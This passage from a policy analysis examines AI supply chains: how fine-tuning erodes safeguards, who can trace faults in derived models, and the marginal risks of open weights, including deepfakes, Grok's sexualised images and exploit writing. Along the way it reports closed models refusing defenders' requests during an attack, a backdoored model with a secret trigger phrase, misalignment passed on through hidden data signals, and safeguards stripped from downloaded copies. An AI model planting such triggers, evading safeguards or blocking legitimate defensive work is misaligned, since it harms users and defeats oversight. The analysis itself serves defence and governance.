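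**Screening customers' data.** In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful requests from a fine-tuning dataset through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged only 17. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better screening was already possible. Screening can't solve the whole problem, because harmless data can also weaken safeguards and contains nothing to flag. Stanford HAI (2024) concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

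*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes rating each training example by how much it is likely to weaken a model's safety, whatever its content. This might catch the nurses' bulleted lists, but it would have more trouble with the effect Clarke and colleagues found, where an example's influence depends on the rest of the dataset. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes another gap, in which number sequences written by a misaligned model could make a second model misaligned, even after researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect seems to require both models to start from the same weights, so it matters mainly to firms that use one copy of a model to write training data for another.

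Repeating the safety tests on the fine-tuned model is the most useful defence against accidental damage, because it doesn't require anyone to know which example caused the harm. It is weaker against a fault that appears only with a particular cue. Qi and colleagues deliberately built a model with such a fault to see whether an audit would catch it. The model gave the most harmful answers 4.2% of the time on their normal test, but 63.3% of the time with a secret phrase.

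### What the clinic's contractor would need to retest

The firm should run the same questions on the original model and on its own version, since a single score can't show what the fine-tuning changed. It would also need to ask enough questions. Li and colleagues found rates of unsafe answers of 1.6% and 4.8% for two of the models they tested. If those were the true rates, 100 questions would produce about two unsafe answers from one model and five from the other, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,100 questions, the firm could expect about 18 and 53.

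Medical risks should come first, including overdoses, drug interactions and medicines in pregnancy. Refusing to answer is not always right. If a patient writes that she has taken too many tablets, the chatbot should tell her to seek emergency care. Li and colleagues found that separate filters around a model blocked some unsafe answers, but often without offering safe help. So the firm should test its filters too, and count unhelpful refusals as failures.

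Some of the firm's test questions should cover subjects unrelated to medicine, such as fraud and malware. The firm never meant to change how the model handles these subjects, but Qi and colleagues found larger losses in safeguards there. The firm should also ask harmless open-ended questions and check the answers for hostility or deception, which a test of refusals would miss.

Hidden faults tend to appear when a question resembles the training data, so the firm should ask some questions in the style of the nurses' examples and others in ordinary language. It should run both sets with and without the clinic's prompt, in case a patient finds a way around it.

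The firm would then have to repeat the work whenever it fine-tunes the model again. If the nurses add 200 answers about hay fever in the spring, last winter's results apply to a model the clinic no longer uses.

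## Who can see the risks once a model has been modified

The six-person firm knows when to repeat its safety tests, because it did the fine-tuning itself. The laboratory that trained the original model probably doesn't know the firm exists. It hasn't seen the nurses' answers, doesn't know a clinic uses the fine-tuned model, and won't hear about a wrong dose unless someone reports it. The firm doesn't know what text the laboratory trained the model on, which faults the laboratory has already found, or how it taught the model to refuse requests. If the original training data contained little about toddlers and the nurses' examples didn't fill the gap, neither the firm nor the laboratory has enough information to notice.

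### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a participant can't see the rest of the chain. This point is usually close, because a company knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but may be unable to find out who else is involved. The clinic knows the firm, the firm knows where it downloaded the model, and the patients know only the clinic.

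Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can reliably assess a model's risks. Doing so requires knowing both how the developer made the model and where people use it, but the developer knows the first and its customers know the second. They therefore doubt that rules based on risk management, which the EU's AI Act relies on, suit this kind of supply chain.

That argument is too pessimistic about a product with a narrow purpose, such as the clinic's chatbot, because a regulator can test the product as a whole. It is much stronger when someone has to find the cause of a fault or judge a model that has no set purpose.

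A chain can also change from one request to the next. In one of the paper's examples, a program detects a face in a video and sends the picture to another company's service, which identifies the person. Depending on the answer, a third system may record the sighting and raise an alert. Nobody can list everyone involved until the program has run. The clinic's chatbot would have the same problem if its scaffolding consulted an outside drug database only for some questions.

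The paper mostly covers API services, where the provider and the customer at least have a contract. People who download open weights may never contact the developer, so the developer may not see even the first step.

### What each form of access reveals

The table gives the usual position in late 2026. Individual contracts can change it.

| Form of access | What the upstream developer sees of requests and answers | What it sees of modifications | Whom it can identify |
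|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API access | Often everything, for about 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption | The prompts customers send, but not the software around them | The customer who pays, seldom the people that customer serves |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's own service | Much the same | The training data and the finished model | The customer who pays |
| Hosting by a cloud company | Everything, a flagged portion or nothing, depending on the model and the contract | Whatever the cloud company passes on | Perhaps nobody, because the customer's account is with the cloud company |
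| Open weights | Nothing, unless someone sends it | Whatever modifiers choose to publish | Only people who make themselves known |

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the labels automatic classifiers gave them. Approved customers can have "zero data retention", under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or answers after handling a request. A clinic has good reason to want this because patients describe their illnesses to its chatbot. The developer may therefore have the least information about the uses where a mistake would do the most harm.

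Developers have begun to restrict such exemptions for their strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models, including Fable 5.2, because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the same reason for a different solution. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic is phasing in its own alternative, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until it is ready, some customers can use Fable without the 30-day rule.

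All these systems mainly check for misuse. An answer that tells a mother to give 15 millilitres instead of 5 looks much like a correct one and breaks no rule about how customers may use the model. To catch it, someone would have to deliberately check the medical content. Longer retention would help far more with catching fraudsters than with catching the clinic's dosing error.

When a cloud company hosts a model, how much the developer sees varies even between models from the same laboratory. Bedrock is Amazon's service for renting other companies' models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that until June 2026, requests that customers sent to Claude models on Bedrock stayed with Amazon. To use Fable 5, customers had to agree to send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, where staff might review them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse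 detection* now states that all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is kept for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, and this rule does not apply to OpenAI's open-weight models. Customers can also choose a setting under which AWS stores nothing and shares nothing with the developer, but they then cannot use models that require retention.

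A developer sees the most when customers fine-tune on its own service. OpenAI keeps the training files until the customer deletes them and doesn't offer zero data retention for fine-tuning jobs. Microsoft, which runs a similar service, checks the training data for harmful content and tests the finished model before the customer can use it.

The customer learns much less from these checks. If Microsoft rejects a dataset, it names a category such as self-harm. The nurses' advice on overdoses could plausibly trigger that filter, and the firm would then have to guess which examples caused it. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe without explaining why. In another, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a model trained on a previously acceptable dataset failed OpenAI's tests, and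 asks whether OpenAI had changed something. A reply mentions an update meant to prevent the problem from recurring. These are individual complaints, and providers have a reason to be vague, since a full explanation would help people slip harmful data past the filter, but the vagueness can leave an honest firm knowing that its model is unsafe without knowing what to fix.

Fine-tuning through a provider may also mean using an older model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists three versions of GPT-4.1, all from April 2025. A firm that wants to fine-tune something newer has a good reason to download open weights instead, and the developer of those weights then sees none of the firm's work.

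### What derived models lose on the way

Public model pages could make up for some of this. On Hugging Face, the maker of a derived model can name its parent (the model it started from), attach a licence and write a model card describing what the model is for, how its maker trained it and where it fails. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used this information from 1.86 million models to draw family trees.

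The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contained 146 derived models across five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descended from just two of those eighteen. If the maker of either one had described its changes badly, everyone further down that branch would have started with poor information.

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models. The licences differed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000. Most changes loosened the terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the licence too. When makers of derived models replaced it, they most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which contains such conditions. A different licence isn't always a breach, because the owner may have given permission. But a firm that downloads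 the derived model may never learn which uses the original developer prohibited.

Derived models also tend to have shorter documentation. Almost every model in a family tree had a card, compared with 67% of all models, but a parent's card was on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Length is a crude measure, since a short card can be clearer than a long, padded one. Automatically generated cards are a more serious problem, because they can record the settings of a training run but won't show that the examples left out toddlers.

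These figures cover only models whose makers named a parent model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, relied on people to search model cards, repositories and papers for the name of the original model, a method that works only if someone recorded the name.

Other researchers are trying to establish parentage from the models themselves. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) uses the way fine-tuning changes a model's knowledge, and tests this on families that include descendants of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses how to tell which of two related models came first. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to identify all of a model's ancestors. Its test collection contained popular models with fewer than 3 billion weights and left out any with no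 named parent. Researchers need to know the right answer to check a method, but these tests give less evidence of how well it would work when people hide where their model came from and may also alter it to defeat the test.

### What developers publish about use

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score was 40.69. Companies did worse on the questions that matter most for tracing harm, averaging 25% on usage data and 29% on impact, a category that includes the products and customers that depend on the model. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all publish open weights, scored zero on usage data.

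The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two numbers are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine old ones unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the compute and energy it used for training.

A company may not publish usage figures because it wants to keep them private or because it doesn't have them. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, admitted that they lacked important information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what. A company gets credit on the index for such an admission if it names whoever holds the information. Writer could therefore score 100% on usage data without having all of it. A law requiring every developer to publish its usage data would get little from developers that can't observe how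 their models are used.

The companies also gave patchy information to people who modify their models. All 13 published a log of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no rules for how they number and retire versions. This makes it harder for downstream developers to be sure which version they are using. The average score for disclosing the contents of training data was 15%, and eight companies scored zero.

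### From a complaint back to the training data

Suppose a pharmacist notices the wrong dose before the mother gives it to her child. The mother mentions it to the clinic at her next appointment, six weeks later, and the clinic finds the saved conversation and sends it to the firm.

The firm first checks the look-up program's log. If the program returned the right line of the medicines list, the fault is probably in the model. The firm then puts the mother's question to its own version and to the original it downloaded, 200 times each. If its own version gives the wrong dose 30 times and the original never does, the fine-tuning probably caused the error. If both give the wrong dose about 30 times, the error was probably already in the original.

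The firm can make this comparison because it holds both sets of weights. It also started directly from the laboratory's model. If it had started from a compressed copy of someone else's medical version, it would have had to repeat the test on each earlier model, and if any parent model's name were missing, it might have been unable to trace the rest.

If both versions give the wrong dose, the firm knows which model contains the fault, but it can't find out why, because only the laboratory can search the training data. The cause could be one bad web page, or thousands of pages that don't distinguish between children of different ages. The model could also have combined several correct facts into a wrong answer, in which case there is no bad page to find.

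The firm can still report the fault if the laboratory accepts such reports. But the laboratory's staff will not have heard of the firm, and may reasonably assume that its changes to the model caused the problem. The firm should therefore also send its results for the original weights, which show that the error occurs without fine-tuning.

With API access, the trail of records could end sooner. A provider that keeps logs for 30 days has normally deleted its copy of the conversation after six weeks. The only remaining records would then be those the clinic or the firm saved.

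If the model's training data were open, the firm could search it for the bad page, although searching that much text would be a large job for six people. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's training data along with its weights and training code.

### From a correction forward to the clinic

Now suppose the laboratory finds the fault first. Its testers notice that the model recommends a ten-year-old's dose for toddlers, and its engineers train a corrected version.

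If the firm uses the laboratory's API, the laboratory can switch the firm to the corrected model and send a warning to the address on the firm's account. The clinic will hear about the fault only if the firm passes the warning on. If the firm fine-tuned the model on the laboratory's service, the laboratory can find the firm's version in its records. Someone still has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, which is easier if the firm hasn't deleted its training file. If a cloud company hosts the model, the laboratory may have to ask that company to forward the warning.

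If the weights are open, the laboratory can publish the corrected version and put a warning on the model's page, though users may not see it. It can also search Hugging Face for models listed as derived from its own and write to their makers. That search won't find the clinic's chatbot if the firm never uploaded it.

Makers of more distant descendants may depend on everyone in between to pass on warnings. Suppose the laboratory warns the makers of all direct descendants, and each maker has an 80% chance of passing the warning on, independently of the others. A model four steps from the original has three makers in between, so the warning would reach its maker about 51% of the time.

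A public warning can also do harm if the fault is a phrase that gets around the model's refusals, because it tells attackers how to exploit every old copy. Only an API provider can avoid this, by fixing the model first and explaining afterwards. The dosing error gives attackers nothing useful, so the laboratory doesn't have this reason to keep quiet about it.

### Registers, incident reports and notices of change

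The risks of a modified model would be easier to see if modifiers recorded where the model came from. A lineage record could contain the exact version of the parent, the kind of data the modifier added, the date and a contact address. Computers can already calculate a short code from a file to identify exact copies of it, but fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the code, so the record would need both the parent's code and the new model's. A lineage record would also show one of the connections between companies. Cobbe and colleagues warn that documents about a single stage, such as model cards, are of limited help when information about such connections is missing.

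A public register of such records would also tell competitors which model each product uses. A private one could avoid this if, for example, Hugging Face let people who download a model leave an address, then forwarded the laboratory's warnings to them without giving the laboratory the list. The firm would hear about the dosing error and would not have to reveal its client or data. A fraudster wouldn't leave an address, but a voluntary register could still work well for accidental faults, which most people want to be told about.

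*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes that companies that host or run models could publish regular reports on how widely people use them. It notes that developers of open models may struggle to track this. Such reports would help a regulator decide which faults are urgent. Download counts are a weak measure of use because one copy might serve a million patients while another sits unused. Cloud companies could count requests, which would be more informative.

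Cobbe and colleagues also consider having providers ask customers who they are and what they are building, as banks do. An API provider would then know about the firm and perhaps the clinic, but probably nobody further down the chain. EU data protection law gives patients a related right to know who received their personal data. But if the clinic doesn't know every company in the chain, it may be able to name only the types of company involved.

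People who notice harm could share what they know through incident reports. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). That is more than the database recorded in all of 2025, so the totals depend heavily on what each organisation counts and how it searches. Neither count measures the rate of harm, because AI use has grown too.

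The details of each report matter more than the number of reports when tracing a fault to the original model. If fifty clinics each see one wrong dose in a year, each may dismiss it as a one-off error. Someone who receives all fifty reports and can sort them by original model would notice the pattern. Every clinic would need to know which model its chatbot runs on, and the contract with the supplier could easily state this.

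A report also needs the exact question and answer, since a small change in wording can make an error disappear. But a child's age, weight, illness and the date of the conversation could identify the child in a small town even after the clinic removes the name. The firm can often protect the child's privacy by inventing a question that produces the same error and sending that to the laboratory instead. The clinic would keep the real conversation in case a health regulator needed it.

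A provider could also help its customers see risks by announcing a new version in advance, describing how its behaviour differs, and keeping the old version running long enough for them to compare the two. The description would have to be specific. A customer would know to retest questions about toddlers after reading "changed doses for children under five", but not after reading "improved medical answers". Trade secrecy is a weak objection, because the provider can describe a change in behaviour without revealing how it made the change.

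Secrecy is a more serious obstacle with training data. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing what they used. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found that by March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the summaries of training data that EU law requires. Yet four of the five summaries they reviewed, mostly from small open-source teams, were good enough. IBM answered every question in the index about how it built its model, including the sources of its licensed data. Disclosure is therefore possible. But IBM put the total cost of one Granite model at about $10 million, and a laboratory that has spent far more to get ahead of its rivals has more to lose by disclosing.

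Even a good summary would be of limited use to the firm, because it would list the main sources of text but probably not whether they covered fever medicine for two-year-olds. The firm would gain more from a list of known faults and the results of the laboratory's medical tests by age group. The laboratory could provide both without disclosing its training data, and a regulator that needed to look for the bad page could search the data in confidence.

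## How much harm wide access adds

The case for restricting access to a model depends on how much harm the access adds. A fraudster who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no log for its developer or a regulator to read. That is a strong reason to restrict the model if he needs it to defraud a clinic's patients, but a weak one if he could defraud them just as well without it.

A model can become widely available through reach, when a company runs it as a service that millions of people use, or through release, when a developer publishes the weights for people to copy. OpenAI could change ChatGPT at any time for all of its more than one billion weekly users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, even if only a few hundred people use them.

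### Six steps for estimating added harm

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to assess marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The 25 researchers include Arvind Narayanan, who opposes the licensing of models, and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had published or hosted many open models. Their method comes from computer security, where analysts describe a specific attack before deciding how much to worry about it.

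The first step is to identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In the clinic's case, a lone fraudster with little money wants patients' insurance details. The second step is to establish the risk that exists without open models. The fraudster could write the email himself or adapt an old one, so the assessor needs to know how often such fraud already succeeds. The third step is to account for existing defences, such as mail filters and browser warnings about fake pages.

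In the fourth step, the assessor looks for evidence of how much risk the open model adds. Better prose won't help the fraudster much if the mail filter catches messages by their links, but it might if patients used to recognise fraud by its bad spelling. The answer also depends on what the open model is compared with. If a closed model would write the same polite email, publishing the weights adds little risk, even if AI in general has made fraud easier.

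The fifth step is to estimate how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, for example with better filters. The sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, one for each commonly discussed kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not show what it costs to distribute, which is probably the larger expense. Gopal and colleagues (2023) warned about biological weapons without comparing a model's help with what was already on the internet.

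The one complete analysis, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), covered sexual images of children. Less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, so the problem was still small. But most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. Thiel and colleagues also described harms that older tools had not caused on this scale, including extra work for police, who have to identify real children in danger among a growing number of convincing fakes.

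Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study doesn't show that a risk is low. The implications of the missing evidence depend on who has to supply it, and under Stein and Dunlop's approval gate, that would be the developer.

### Sexual images of real people

Kapoor and colleagues found the clearest added harm in sexual images of people who did not consent to them. Before foundation models, people made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used simpler AI to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight models also let people create a version of the model that depicts one particular person. Once someone shares that version, people with no technical skill can use it. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests, but people can get around the safeguards on a copy they control.

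In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the versions that people had shared publicly. On Civitai, a site that hosts image models, they found 34,439 tagged as depicting a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. In a separate sample that they labelled by hand, 96% of the roughly 2,000 models of identifiable people depicted women. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

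These figures don't show how many abusive images people made. One download might lead to thousands of images or none, and some users may have wanted an ordinary portrait. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicitly sexual tag. But creators had a reason to hide a sexual purpose that broke the site's rules, and the count leaves out models shared privately.

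The study also suggests that hosts can limit the problem. Civitai banned realistic depictions of children and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce abuse images. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there built to produce realistic images of children. The site's rules on adults were looser, prohibiting sexual images of real people on the site but not clearly prohibiting models of people who hadn't agreed. Uploading was also concentrated. One user had posted 975 of the celebrity models, so banning a few accounts could remove many of them, though not the copies people had already downloaded.

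The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks sexual images of children online, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. These figures exclude videos. With videos included, the 2025 total was 8,029, according to Henrys, in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025*. Children have also reported more apparently faked pictures. Report Remove, a service that blocks intimate images from appearing online, had already received 420 such reports in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

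The foundation can count only what its analysts find, so part of the rise could come from more searching. The totals are still good evidence that the harm is growing. But they don't separate images made with open-weight models from those made through a company's service, so they can't show how much of the harm a ban on publishing weights would have prevented.

Such a ban would come too late for the image models already in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many of these models run on ordinary personal devices, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. They recommend acting against versions tailored for abuse and against the distribution of the images. British law now does both by prohibiting the images and making it a crime to adapt a model to produce sexual images of children or to give such a model to others.

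### What Grok did without a download

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. They could post a request without downloading anything, and Grok published the altered picture where anyone could see it.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, shared a picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok over the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children in a slightly longer period.

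The group's estimate for children, about 23,000, comes from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000. If the group classified the images correctly, sampling error would put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says that the group didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures made only from a written description. The total is therefore a poor count of victims, but even a small fraction of it would represent a lot of people.

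Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, so Grok mainly added ease of use and an audience. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a still image, so that figure isn't directly comparable to the number of images Grok made. People had to seek out that forum, while Grok posted its pictures on a network that the victims and their colleagues might use every day.

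Because the company ran the service, it could also change it. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images, and the following week it said it would block requests to put real people in revealing clothes. But Grok's separate app and website still produced sexual content in private. The company was still adding restrictions there in October, when it stopped British users from generating pornography, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

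A company that keeps control of its model can stop the harm, but may have little desire to. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. A rule that applied only to published weights would not have addressed any of this.

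Control at least gives a regulator someone to investigate, but the investigations have been slow. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one in January and by October had gathered its evidence but issued no provisional finding. The EU's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

Platforms can also limit the damage after someone has made an image, whichever model they used. In November Ofcom proposed that platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. It already expects them to use hash matching, which calculates a digital fingerprint of a known image and blocks uploads that match it. This works well against copies, but a new image has no fingerprint on file until somebody finds or reports it.

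### When attackers and defenders use the same model

A model that finds weaknesses in software helps the people who repair it as well as those who attack it, whereas defending against sexual deepfakes doesn't require making them. Partly for this reason, Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open-weight models added little cybersecurity risk. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and the researchers knew of no confirmed case of a successful attack using an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

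That last assumption looks less safe now. Firefox's developers publish the code for some security fixes before users receive the update, which gives attackers a clue to the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled attackers have long studied fixes for the same purpose, but the model makes the work cheap enough to repeat for many more flaws.

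Defenders can respond by delivering updates sooner after publishing a fix, and they might use the same model to identify the most urgent fixes. But a fix protects only those who install it, and a clinic without a programmer may leave an old browser running for months. Defenders have to reach every such clinic, because an attacker can succeed by finding one that hasn't updated.

Open-weight models have also helped in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use closed models in its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM instead. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,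 it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Papadatos is right about hospitals, but the refusals are still a drawback of safeguards that can't distinguish defenders from attackers. A provider could reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But an organisation that nobody thought to vet would still need something it could use during an attack.

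### How far open-weight models trail

Restricting a closed model keeps a dangerous ability from the public only until an open-weight model has it too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures this delay for hacking. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

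Several others have made similar estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a calculation by Mozilla, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises one by the engineer Sebastian Raschka.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
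| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | Roughly 2 to 6 months |

The estimates are fairly close, given that they use different tests and models. They don't show that the lag is still shrinking, since Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's July range. AISI also warns that its results can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If progress speeds up, a four-month lag will also mean a larger gap in ability.

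These numbers may understate how far behind a lone attacker is. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of the summer, needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leader, and the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 below. A well-funded gang can rent the hardware. It might also use a hosting company's copy, but the host could then monitor its requests.

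The lag gives a rough timescale for what Anderljung and colleagues call the proliferation problem. If Anthropic or OpenAI restricts a model with a new hacking ability, defenders may have about four to seven months before something similar is available without the restrictions. How much that helps depends on how fast they repair flaws. If they repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have repaired 34% after four months, 52% after seven and 65% after ten. If the lag fell from ten months to four, they would have time for only about half as many repairs.

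The same reasoning applies to identity checks and API filters. They are worth having against people who want to attack now or can't run a large model themselves, but they are a poor basis for a rule meant to keep an ability from a patient criminal for years. A government could try to extend the delay by also restricting open-weight models, but the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of new models reportedly doesn't cover them.

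### What people gain from open weights

The marginal-risk framework covers only the added harm from publishing a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues say it offers no way to weigh that harm against the benefits, or to count what people lose when a developer keeps its weights private.

Much safety research is impossible without the weights. Domingues and colleagues needed them to compare how eight models changed after the same bad training, and AISI uses them in some of its safety work. Researchers also need a model that stays the same, because they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after its provider has retired it. Some need a model without safeguards. Park and colleagues simulated how people behave online, including how they insult each other, and most closed models would have refused to do this. Some questions require the training data as well as the weights, such as whether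 a model exaggerates the biases in that data.

Open-weight models have also put pressure on prices. Mozilla estimates that the cost of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and it gives open models much of the credit (*Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Business Standard). Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy. Hardware and software also improved over the same period, so it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to competition. Publishing weights does little to reduce concentration among chip suppliers, because a start-up that gets its model for free still has to buy or rent chips from one of a few companies.

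The clinic mainly gains local control over its patients' messages and the model itself. The firm can also decide what the chatbot should refuse, including how it handles questions about overdoses, which a general provider might block entirely. But the firm also takes on the security work and updates that an API provider would otherwise handle.

In July the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Many of the signatories make money from open models or the chips that run them. The benefits of open models can still be real, but the people who profit from a release are often not the ones it could harm, such as a woman whose face appears in a deepfake.

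### Many releases, each with a small added risk

Small risks can add up even if every assessment of marginal risk is accurate. Suppose each new open-weight model makes a certain kind of fraud 2% more damaging. An assessor who compares each model with those already available will report a small added risk every time, but after 20 releases the damage will be 49% higher.

Kapoor and colleagues' second step avoids part of this problem if an assessor follows it literally and measures the existing risk without any open models. But they also allow other comparisons, and a developer deciding whether to publish has an obvious reason to compare its model with what people can already download. Closed models also raise the baseline, so if they make fraud easier every year, an open model that only matches them will seem to add no risk.

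A new open image model can add harm even when people are already misusing an earlier one. People had been making deepfakes with Stable Diffusion for two years when Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. Flux produced better images and was easier to customise. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models to Civitai rose sharply at the same time and reached almost 2,400 in December. In their labelled sample, 29% of Flux versions depicted identifiable people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion versions. The timing suggests that Flux contributed to the increase, though it doesn't prove that Flux caused all of it.

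Risks don't always accumulate in this way. A fraudster needs only one model that writes a convincing email, and gains nothing from ten more of the same quality. Defences may also improve between releases. The objection is strongest where each model is somewhat better than the last at something people couldn't already do well, and where defenders are slow to respond.

The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. A laboratory that withholds its weights may achieve little if a rival publishes an equally good model a month later, so for that laboratory the small figure may be accurate. A regulator with authority over both should consider their releases together. It could compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do at the start of 2026. In the fraud example, it would see the damage building up after the first few releases and could tighten its rules before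 the twentieth. But its rules would not bind laboratories abroad, and most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

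## When a modified model counts as a new one in law

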